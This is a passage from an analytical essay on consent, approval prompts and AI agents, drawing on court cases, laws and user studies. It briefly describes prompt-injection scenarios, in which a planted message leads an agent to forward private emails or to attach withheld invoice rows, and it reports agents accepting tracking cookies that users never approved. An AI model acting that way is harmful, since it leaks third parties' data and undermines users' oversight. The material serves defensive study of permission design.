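Alternatively, the company can vet users itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold under two names. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, presumably because Fable's safeguards would interfere with some of their legitimate work.

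When access requires an application, wanting the capability is no longer enough to get it. A criminal would have to pass as a real organisation, take over an account that belongs to one, or find a willing employee inside. These things do happen, but they take more effort than ticking a box and leave more evidence. Because Anthropic runs the model on servers it controls, it can also withdraw access if an organisation turns out to be lying.

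The check can make access harder for honest people. A security researcher who works alone may have no organisation to apply through, and a small hospital may not have anyone with time for the paperwork. How much safety the check adds depends on how well the company examines applications, which outsiders can't easily judge. If the company approved everyone with a company email address, the application would offer little more protection than a tick-box.

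Checking is much less useful for models that people download. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, lets publishers require users to fill in a form before downloading the files, and either approve requests automatically or review each one. Meta's form for its Llama 3.1 models required users to accept a licence that banned various harmful uses and to give their name, date of birth, country and employer, all of which someone with bad intentions could invent.

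Even a careful review of applicants controls only who downloads a model first. In February 2023 Meta released the original LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and about a week later somebody posted the files on the forum 4chan. Anyone could then run the model without agreeing to anything, and Meta had no way to disable those copies. A licence form does very little to keep a dangerous capability from someone who wants it, though it can still be worthwhile for a company that cares about its legal rights, since a business that breaks the terms has something to lose.

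### Watching the driver

Carmakers have relied on similar warnings for years, and some now check whether drivers follow them. Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with automatic steering that keeps the car in its lane. It is a "Level 2" system, which means the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the opt-in and warnings for automatic steering in a 2019 Tesla Model S. The owner had to enable the feature on the touchscreen while parked. Each time he used it, a message told him to keep his hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over. The electronic manual contained several pages of warnings, including one that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads.

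An owner can accept all of this sincerely and still look at his phone ten minutes later. A camera can catch that because it monitors what he does, not what he agreed to. Tesla's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning* describes a feature that uses a cabin camera to judge whether the driver is paying attention and alerts him if he isn't. He can turn the alerts off, but they return on the next drive. Claude Code's bypass warning, by contrast, never returns once the user has accepted it.

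Driver-monitoring cameras can miss a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else, and their alerts still depend on the driver to respond. NTSB (2026), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, listed "driver monitoring system limitations" and insufficient federal oversight among the problems in its March report on Ford's partial automation.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot near his home in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

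Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing among other things that Autopilot's design was defective and its warnings were inadequate. Tesla replied that the manual and the on-screen messages were adequate, according to Quimbee, a website that summarises court cases.

The driver's testimony helped Tesla. McGee said he had understood that Autopilot didn't make the car self-driving, and that it was his job to notice and react to stop signs. He had also pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's 45 mph limit, and the car had shown an alert that cruise control would not brake. Tesla could point out that people drop their phones in ordinary cars too, and that drivers without Autopilot had run the same stop sign.

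But the plaintiffs said that McGee also believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle in its path. If so, McGee had learned his responsibilities from the warnings but was still dangerously mistaken about what the car could do. He could have agreed to all the warnings and still thought it was safe to reach for the phone.

Tesla also had evidence that its warnings weren't working on him. In the three months he owned the car, McGee had 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but didn't significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. It also let him use Autopilot on the two-lane country road where he crashed, although its manual advised against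 using it on such roads.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee, the driver, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee's admission that he knew the rules didn't clear the company. He had already settled with the plaintiffs, and the jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.57 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

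Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a CarComplaints article critical of her ruling, she thought that McGee might have had trouble reading the warnings in the manual and that they were more like "instructions" than warnings.

The 23 strikeouts are more useful evidence for other companies, because one crash can't show how often warnings fail and a jury may be moved by sympathy for the victims. A company that records how people use a risky feature can identify users who ignore its warnings, and could restrict them without taking the feature away from everyone else. AI companies that run their agents online often have such records.

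Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026 a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would expand product liability law by requiring carmakers to adopt non-standard features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict overturned, or at least the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation, according to iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If the court applied that limit to the $42.57 million in compensation, Tesla would owe about $170 million instead of $243 million.

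## When someone other than the person at risk agrees

A Tesla driver saw the company's warnings, but Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were standing where he crashed, never did. AI products also often expose people to risks that someone else accepted. An agent accepts terms that its user never sees, a user connects an inbox containing other people's secrets, or a parent agrees on behalf of a child.

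If consent waives an obligation, as Manson and O'Neill argue, a person can normally waive only obligations that others owe her. To agree for somebody else, she needs authority from that person or from the law, and reading the screen more carefully doesn't give her that authority.

### An agent that accepts cookies

Cookies are small files that let a website, or the advertisers on it, recognise a browser when it returns. European law generally requires websites to ask before they use cookies for tracking, which is why so many pages open with a banner. When an agent browses for a user, it deals with the banner, and the user may never learn that there was one.

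Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Consent*, measured what agents do with these banners. They built mock websites, including shopping and weather pages, that opened with a cookie dialog blocking the content. They then ran 24,120 trials in a real browser with six models from 2024 and 2025, varying the design of the dialog. In some trials the agent had no instruction about privacy, and in others it had an order to deny all cookies. These are the shares of dialogs that the agents accepted:

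| Model | No privacy instruction | Told to deny all cookies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.0% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.1% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 73.9% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 70.3% | 3.2% |
| All six | 84.5% | 14.4% |

The percentages cover only trials in which the agent explicitly answered the dialog. In a third condition, the task was an emergency. If Saito and colleagues divided the trials evenly among the three conditions, agents still accepted cookies in about 65% of all trials without a privacy instruction.

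Most of these models could refuse when given a reason to. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly nine in ten dialogs when nobody had mentioned privacy, and almost none when told to deny them. It evidently understood the buttons, but treated the dialog as something to clear so it could get the weather forecast. A more capable model won't necessarily behave differently if nobody tells it what the user wants.

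The website's designer also had a lot of influence on whether agents accepted. With no privacy instruction, agents accepted 95.1% of dialogs that highlighted the "accept" button and 61.8% of those that highlighted "decline". A design that Saito and colleagues call a "consequence banner" cut acceptance to 24.6%. When the dialog had no "decline" button, agents with no instruction always accepted, and agents told to deny everything still accepted 46.7% of the time. To obey that instruction, an agent might have had to abandon the page.

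Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent wrongly accepts 1.8% of dialogs and its mistakes are independent, it has a 30% chance of wrongly accepting a dialog on at least one of 20 websites. At 14.4%, the chance is about 96%. Agents might make fewer mistakes on real websites than on these mock ones, several of which used manipulative designs.

One unwanted cookie does little harm, and an agent that accepts it may only be copying its user, since plenty of people click "Accept" without thinking. The study is more worrying for what it suggests about how agents treat other requests for agreement. An agent that accepts cookies to get to a page might also accept a free trial that turns into a subscription, though Saito and colleagues didn't test that.

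### Does the agent's click bind the user?

An AI agent's agreement can often bind its user to a contract. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which automated programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. A user whose agent ticks "I agree" on a travel website therefore can't escape the contract merely by pointing out that she never saw the box. She has a better argument if she asked the agent to compare prices and it bought a ticket, because she hadn't authorised a purchase.

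European data protection law requires consent to the use of personal data to be specific and informed. Saito and colleagues doubt that an agent's click meets this standard when the user doesn't know about it. But the tracking software treats the agent's click the same as the user's and starts collecting data, and she can't object until she finds out.

The EU has been considering automating these choices by having browsers send the user's preference to every website. In June 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, was still working through compromise texts. The International Center for Law & Economics worries that regulators will readily accept automated refusals but reject automated opt-ins as not specific enough.

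A refusal is binding even when the person refusing knows very little, but an agreement made with so little knowledge isn't. That asymmetry seems right to careful readers of the philosophy of consent, and the same rule would suit AI agents. An agent that declines tracking without asking leaves its user's rights as they were, while one that accepts gives some of them away. The drawback is that some websites would work less well, or would charge for what advertising now funds.

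### Taking it back

Suppose a user asks her agent to plan a trip. It gives her passport number to another company's booking agent, which passes it to an insurer's agent. She then changes her mind and disconnects her agent, but the booking company and the insurer still have the number.

Her withdrawal has to follow the same route as the data to reach the insurer. Each company must have recorded where it sent the number, and must act on the withdrawal and pass it on. If each one passed on 90% of withdrawals, only 59% would get through five hand-offs. European law requires a company that erases someone's data to tell the recipients, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Companies can plausibly claim this exception when the data has passed through a long chain of agents.

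Jenkins and colleagues point out that a person supervising an agent may see only the final result, while another company controls the logs of the agent's steps. Better logs would help, but they would also create a privacy problem, because a complete record of everyone who received a passport number would also show where the user has travelled. The experts suggest records that reveal different details to different people, such as a regulator and an engineer. None of these measures would get the passport number back from a company that has lost track of it or wants to keep it.

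### Amazon v. Perplexity

A user can also authorise an agent to do something on a website whose owner objects. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed to use the Amazon store. Perplexity went ahead, and declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant's visits. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

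On 9 March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's password-protected systems while the case continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a company that logged in to Facebook with its customers' permission after Facebook had told it to stop. The appeals court in that case compared the company to a man who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank. Once the bank has thrown him out, he needs its permission as well as his friend's to return.

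Chesney's order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The court overturned it on 4 August, according to Reuters' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* (2026).

The court decided who had accessed Amazon's computers, not whether the customers' permission was enough. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, so the judges held that the user had accessed Amazon and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person". Since Perplexity itself probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, it didn't need Amazon's permission under the hacking law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent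 ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly.

The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. So the website's permission still matters, and the user may be the one who needs it. The judges were uneasy about this and read the law narrowly partly because Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary shoppers to criminal liability. In comments on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users instead. He thinks it would be bad if people had to check whether they had permission to visit each website they use.

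On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Shoppers who tried to use it saw a popup saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Hardly any of those customers can have read the conditions. Amazon also filed a new complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of making a claim to the appeals court that was inconsistent with data from its own servers. If Amazon proves that, it could undermine a ruling that depended heavily on how the software works.

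The case shows that one person's permission doesn't replace another's, but it's a weak example of danger to a third party. Amazon has a commercial interest in shoppers seeing its advertisements, and the Ninth Circuit found its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. The people an agent could harm most are often private individuals, who can't block it or hire lawyers.

### Six hundred people in one inbox

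Suppose a woman connects her email to an agent. Her inbox holds messages from 600 people. Her brother has written about his cancer treatment, a neighbour has sent his bank details, and a friend who is hiding from a violent ex-husband has sent her new address. The agent reads a message containing a prompt injection and forwards a batch of old emails to a stranger.

She accepted this risk when she connected the account. The other 600 people didn't, and most of them don't know that the agent exists. Invented figures show how this can distort her decision:

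- The agent saves her time worth $300 a year.
- It has a 1% chance each year of leaking the inbox.
- A leak would cost her $2,000, so her own expected loss is $20 a year.
- It would cost the others $100 each on average, or $60,000 in total, so their expected loss is $600 a year.

The agent is worthwhile if she considers only herself, because she gains $280 a year on average, but it does $320 more harm than good when everybody is counted. The average also doesn't show how unequal the harm is, since most of the 600 would lose nothing and the friend could die.

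Most people care about their friends, so she might well consider their interests. But to do that she would have to remember what they have sent her over the years, and a connection screen that lists "read your email" won't remind her of the address.

One objection is that the correspondents accepted some risk when they pressed "Send", since they knew she might lose her phone, forward a message or choose a bad password. This is partly right, particularly for a newsletter or a dinner invitation. But the friend trusted a particular person to be discreet. O'Neill holds that people consent to an act under a description. On that view, the friend agreed to let her read the address, but it doesn't follow that the friend agreed to let software read it and act on instructions from strangers.

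Asking everyone isn't realistic either, because it would take 600 requests, and one refusal could stop her from using the agent on her own account. We also don't require such consent elsewhere. Drivers put pedestrians at some risk without asking them, and a rule against imposing any risk without consent would make ordinary life impossible.

Under a more workable standard proposed by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians accept cars partly because they also ride in them and buy what lorries deliver. Email agents might meet this standard one day, if nearly everyone used them and leaks were rare. At present the friend bears a serious risk so that the woman with the agent can answer email faster. If it is impossible to get the friend's consent, the risk has to be low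 enough to impose on her without it, and neither woman controls how low it is. If the friend is injured, she isn't bound by the company's liability clauses as the user is, because she signed nothing.

### The ban on nudification apps

"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic fake nude. The user can agree to the company's terms, but the person in the picture suffers the humiliation. General-purpose products can cause the same harm. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that regulators have investigated xAI's Grok for generating sexual images of real people, many of them women and minors, without their consent.

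Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The person must consent to the particular generation or manipulation, so someone who agreed to pose for a photograph, even a nude one, hasn't thereby agreed to what an AI system makes of it. An adult performer can still license fakes of herself.

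There is no such exception for child sexual abuse material. It is illegal even if the child or a parent agreed.

A company breaks the rule if its system is intended for making this material. It also breaks the rule if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without making significant technical changes to it, and the company lacks reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent this. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

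An image company can't easily find out whether the person in an uploaded photograph has agreed. A box that says "I have this person's permission" is probably not a reliable safeguard, since a man who wants to humiliate his former girlfriend will tick it and lie. The company could contact the person depicted and verify her identity, or it could refuse all such requests, which is much cheaper. I expect a rule built around consent will mostly lead general-purpose products to block these images even when the person depicted has agreed.

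The ban's rule on using such systems applies to "deployers", a term the AI Act defines to exclude people acting for purely personal reasons. Victims of a private individual may therefore have to rely on criminal and privacy law. People can also run a downloaded image model on their own computers, where no company can refuse the request. The ban is days old, so there is no evidence yet on how many images it prevents.

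### When the user is a child

Consent requires the capacity to make the decision. Doctors who assess capacity usually ask whether a patient can understand the relevant information, see how it applies to her own situation, reason about the options and express a choice. Capacity depends on the decision, so a bright 14-year-old may be able to decide whether to use a chatbot for algebra but not to judge whether months of confiding in it will make her lonelier.

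Software companies can't assess every user like this, so they use age. Age also has legal consequences, since minors in most US states can cancel most of the contracts they make. A company therefore has a weak legal argument if it relies on a 16-year-old's acceptance of its liability clause, which matters in cases like *Raine v. OpenAI*.

The usual minimum of 13 comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a 1998 US law. It requires an online service to get verifiable consent from a parent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or its operator actually knows that the user is under 13. The operator of a general-purpose service that asks for a date of birth and receives a false one can say it didn't know, so it has little reason to check further.

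Lying about one's age is easy, and parents often help. In 2011 Eszter Hargittai, danah boyd and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14, when Facebook's minimum age was 13. Of the parents of 12-year-olds, 55% said their child had an account. Among those parents, 82% had known when the child signed up, and 76% had helped create the account. These parents had effectively consented, but in a way that hid the child's age from Facebook. Facebook then treated the child as older, so the child lost any protection that depended on age.

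A company can instead estimate age from how people use the product, or ask for an identity document. Estimates produce many false alarms when most users are adults. Suppose 5% of 10 million users are under 18, and the software correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would flag 450,000 minors and 475,000 adults, and miss 50,000 minors. Wrongly flagged adults could show identification to remove the restrictions, but they would have to trust the company with their documents in order to protect other people's children.

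### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. They say ChatGPT encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence, and gave dangerous medical advice.

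The states also allege that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent or appropriate steps to find out whether its users were children. Some of these claims, such as Montana's, rest on state privacy law. The states call the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings part of a façade of safety and describe some of its guardrails as easy to get around. A day earlier, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data.

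OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter guardrails. The company said that "no system can be perfect" and that it wanted policies covering the whole industry. That is a reasonable response to the claim that it neglected safety, but it doesn't address the allegation about children's data.

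No court has ruled on these claims. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). The allegation about age checks could be awkward for both sides. The better OpenAI becomes at recognising teenagers to protect them, the harder it will be to argue that it can't tell which users are children. But the states also accuse OpenAI of taking too much data, and nearly any serious age check would require the company to learn more about its users.

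### In defence of asking parents

A parent's agreement isn't really consent, because the parent isn't the one at risk. American paediatricians call it "permission", and they also seek the child's own "assent" when the child is old enough. Parents have this authority for the child's benefit, so it doesn't allow them to trade the child's safety for their own convenience.

There is still a good case for asking parents. Someone has to decide for a seven-year-old, and parents know things about their child that no company does, such as whether she has been depressed or is unusually mature. Families also disagree about what children should read and discuss, and many would rather settle that at home than leave it to OpenAI or a legislature.

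The case for parental consent is weaker for teenagers. A 16-year-old might need to ask about something she can't discuss with her parents, or about the parents themselves. Parents also can't supervise something they don't know about. In a 2024 survey by Common Sense Media, a US group that advises families on technology, only 37% of parents whose teenagers had used generative AI thought their child had used it. Parents have probably become more aware since then.

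The best-known figures on the use of parental controls come from social media, and they are low. Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, told the US Senate in January 2024 that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States. About 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts to a parent's through its Family Center, which is about 2% of the US total if they were all American. The Washington Post reported the same month that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022, and that only a single-digit percentage of the parents using it had changed any settings.

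Parents may take chatbots more seriously after the publicity about teenage suicides, so the figures for ChatGPT could be higher. But the parents who set up controls are probably the ones who were already paying attention, and their children may need the controls least. If 10% of families use the controls, and the controls prevent half of the harm in an average family, they prevent 5% of the harm overall, or less if the children at greatest risk are in the other 90%.

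Even a parent who sets up all the available controls has limited power. When OpenAI introduced its parental controls in September 2025, a parent could set quiet hours and switch off features such as voice and memory, but couldn't read the conversations. The teenager had to agree to link the accounts and could unlink them at any time, though OpenAI would then notify the parent. This gives 16-year-olds some privacy, which many of them need, but the protection lasts only as long as the teenager wants it to, unless the parent acts on the notice.

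## Better prompts and permissions set in advance

Approval prompts mostly fail because people see too many of them or because the prompt leaves out what matters. Researchers have recently tested several ways to ask fewer questions and make each one clearer. The software can reuse an answer for similar actions, show what an action would lead to, let the user write rules beforehand, or predict the user's answer. Some of the results are encouraging, but people who wrote their own rules let more unwanted actions through.

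### Permission for a folder instead of a tool

"Always allow" often covers a whole tool, far more than the user has in mind. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is answering a product enquiry and asks to search the user's files for a price. The user is tired of prompts and chooses "always allow" for the search tool. Later the agent uses the same tool to search his entire home folder, and emails out sensitive files it finds there.

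Their alternative, ConLeash, sits between the agent and its tools and limits what each permission allows. It describes every tool call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting. It describes permissions the same way, so it can check whether an earlier permission covers a new call.

Suppose the photographer's agent asks to read one page of his website. ConLeash lets him grant permission for that file, its folder, or something wider. He chooses the folder, so the agent may read ordinary files there.

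| What the agent tries next | Result |
|---|---|
| Read another page in the folder | Runs without a prompt |
| Delete that page | Asks, because he allowed only reading |
| Read his SSH key | Asks, because the key is sensitive and in another folder |
| Email the page to a customer | Asks, because the page would leave his computer |

Li and colleagues arrange the possible permissions in a lattice, where each permission lies above the narrower ones it includes. Reading one file lies below reading its folder, which lies below reading the whole disk. Reading the whole disk lies neither above nor below deleting one folder, so permission for one never implies permission for the other. A call φ fits within a permission φ′, written φ ⊑ φ′, only if it fits in all four respects.

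When two rules cover the same call, the narrower one applies, so a ban on the tax folder overrides permission to read the disk. If the rules conflict and neither is narrower, ConLeash asks the user. The user can also write hard limits in plain English, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients, and no later permission overrides them. To enforce these limits, ConLeash tracks sensitive data as the agent handles it. If the agent compresses a secret file and tries to email the archive, the archive still counts as sensitive.

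Li and colleagues compared ConLeash with tool-wide prompts in one-hour video sessions with 16 people, who did three tasks with each. Participants granted a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with tool-wide prompts. With ConLeash, 41.9% of tool calls ran without a new prompt because they fell inside a boundary the participant had already approved. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

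People seem more willing to make a lasting decision when they can limit it. But these figures only cover the permissions participants granted, so they don't show whether participants noticed when the agent overstepped. It did so in four of the six tasks, for example by emailing confidential revenue figures to outside contractors. ConLeash prompted participants again at those points, but Li and colleagues don't report how often participants refused.

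The participants were probably also more careful than usual because one of the researchers was on the call with them. Thirteen of the 16 had said beforehand that they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, yet they chose it in only about one decision in eight with the ordinary prompts.

To test ConLeash on real work, Li and colleagues replayed 50 sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. They counted 291 calls that crossed a boundary. ConLeash detected 278 of these, or 95.5%, while Claude Code's automated reviewer stopped only six. The comparison overstates the reviewer's weakness, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the reviewer looks for dangerous actions, while a crossing is any step beyond what the user has already allowed. Many crossings may have been harmless. If every crossing had led to a prompt, the developers would have answered about one for every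 five tool calls. In a session of 200 calls, that is 40 prompts, which is far fewer than one for every call but still a lot.

ConLeash also depends on a language model to label each call before fixed logic checks it against the rules, and a wrong label can cause a missed or unnecessary prompt. Labelling took 4.69 seconds per call, which would add about 16 minutes to a session of 200 calls unless the software could reuse earlier labels. The software enforced 45 of the 48 hard limits that participants wrote. One of the three it failed to enforce was "don't touch my photos", which was too vague for the system to interpret, although an ordinary person would word the limit that way.

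Precise permissions can be hard to take back too. Suppose a user lets an agent read her calendar for October and later for the whole year. If she removes the October permission, the agent can still read October under the year-long one. *AC4A* (2026), which describes another system of fine-grained permissions, leaves users to manage such overlaps.

### Permitted steps, forbidden result

Even a precise prompt usually shows one action, and sometimes the danger lies in how several actions fit together. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give this example:

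1. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send her auditor the summary totals only.
2. The agent opens the invoices, as it must to do the job.
3. A note from a vendor contains a prompt injection, which leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
4. The agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user has allowed the email tool, approved the auditor and expects a report to go out. Nothing in the final request looks wrong. But if she clicks "Allow", the auditor receives the rows she wanted to withhold.

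Hossain and colleagues designed an interface for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It records the agent's tool calls directly instead of relying on the agent's account of them. It also links each new file the agent makes to every file used to make it. The legitimate totals also come from the raw rows, so the software has to check how the agent made the file as well as where its contents came from.

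The prompt shows the user's original instruction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. The line "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" appears just above the buttons. The prompt includes no verdict on whether this breaks her rule, but she can open the recorded steps and decide.

To test the design, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

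| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People approved unsafe requests less than half as often with the ledger as with the short description, but approved harmless ones only slightly less often. The ledger therefore helped them tell the two apart and didn't just make them refuse more.

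Most of that improvement came from giving them more information. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, arranged differently. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the ledger. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the arrangement may have made no difference. If the true effect is about 7.9 points, even a study twice as large would have roughly an even chance of producing an interval that includes zero.

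The difference in comprehension is uncertain for the same reason. But ledger users decided about five seconds faster than log users, and the interval for that difference narrowly excludes zero.

The ledger is slower than an ordinary prompt, though. A hundred decisions would take about 55 minutes with the ledger and 27 minutes with the short description. People who won't read a one-line command are unlikely to read a ledger hundreds of times a day. It makes more sense for a few serious actions, such as sending files to someone outside the company.

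The ledger didn't help when a violation depended on several intermediate steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they had the ledger or the log. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three files on its way out.

The volunteers also saw statements that were correct by design. In a separate test, the software behind the ledger detected 107 of 120 violations. When it misses one in real use, the user may see a specific, reassuring but incomplete account of what the agent is about to do, which could be worse than a vague prompt. Hossain and colleagues think the next study should include deliberately wrong summaries to test whether people notice.

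### Rules written by the user

A user could also make her decisions before the agent starts, when she isn't in a hurry. Yan tested this in the experiment where people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant for a simulated day. While other groups approved every action or had help from an automated reviewer, 35 participants wrote rules. They chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

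| | Approved every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

Unwanted actions are those that went beyond the user's request. The assistant still completed most of the required actions in every group, including 96.9% with the automated reviewer. Rules reduced the number of prompts, but the apparent saving in time, after counting the time people spent writing the rules, may be due to chance. The saving would presumably grow over weeks, since people write the rules only once.

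People with rules blocked a smaller share of unwanted actions than people who approved everything themselves. After adjustment, the difference was 20 percentage points, with an interval from 8 to 32. People with rules also blocked fewer than people with the automated reviewer, but that difference wasn't reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The main reason is that participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 unwanted actions still came to them as prompts, and they approved 133 of those (67%). People who saw every prompt approved only 40% of the same kinds of action. For example, 17 of the 23 rule-writers who were asked whether the assistant could read their private messages said yes, compared with 12 of the 34 people who saw every prompt.

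Some difference in approvals is expected, because anyone who strongly objected to an action could choose "never" and would then see no prompt about it. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the overall figure of 39.6% includes everything those rules blocked. Perhaps people who had written rules felt protected and relaxed, though Yan's data can't show that. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers after the initial random assignment. The gap was just as large among the rule-writers who were part of that assignment, but there were only 16 of them.

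Users who choose "ask me first" out of caution only postpone the decision until they are busy. In this experiment, all 70 actions that touched private information were unwanted. If all 35 participants had chosen "never" for that category, their rules would have blocked all these actions without affecting any required task, but only 10 did. The participants couldn't have known that every such action would be unwanted, and it is reasonable to want an assistant that can read a bank statement someday.

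The categories were also very broad. "Spend money" covered both the taxi the user had requested and an airport lounge pass she hadn't. Participants in the ConLeash study, who were deciding about a particular file or recipient, committed to rules more readily. The two studies are too different to compare directly, but they suggest that people find it easier to set a narrow rule when an example is in front of them. Yan proposes that software could detect when someone keeps approving messages to the same person and suggest a rule for that recipient.

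A real product would also have to match each tool to the right rule. Yan did this by hand for the experiment and tested an automatic classifier separately. With a "never" rule in place, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered.

### Predicting what the user would say

If people don't want to write rules, software could infer their preferences from their past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 205 people train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with which tools. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who surveyed developers about approvals.) A language model then predicted each person's other decisions from the ones it had seen, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy. It also received suggestions from a second system, which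 looked for people who had made similar decisions, much as a film recommendation service does.

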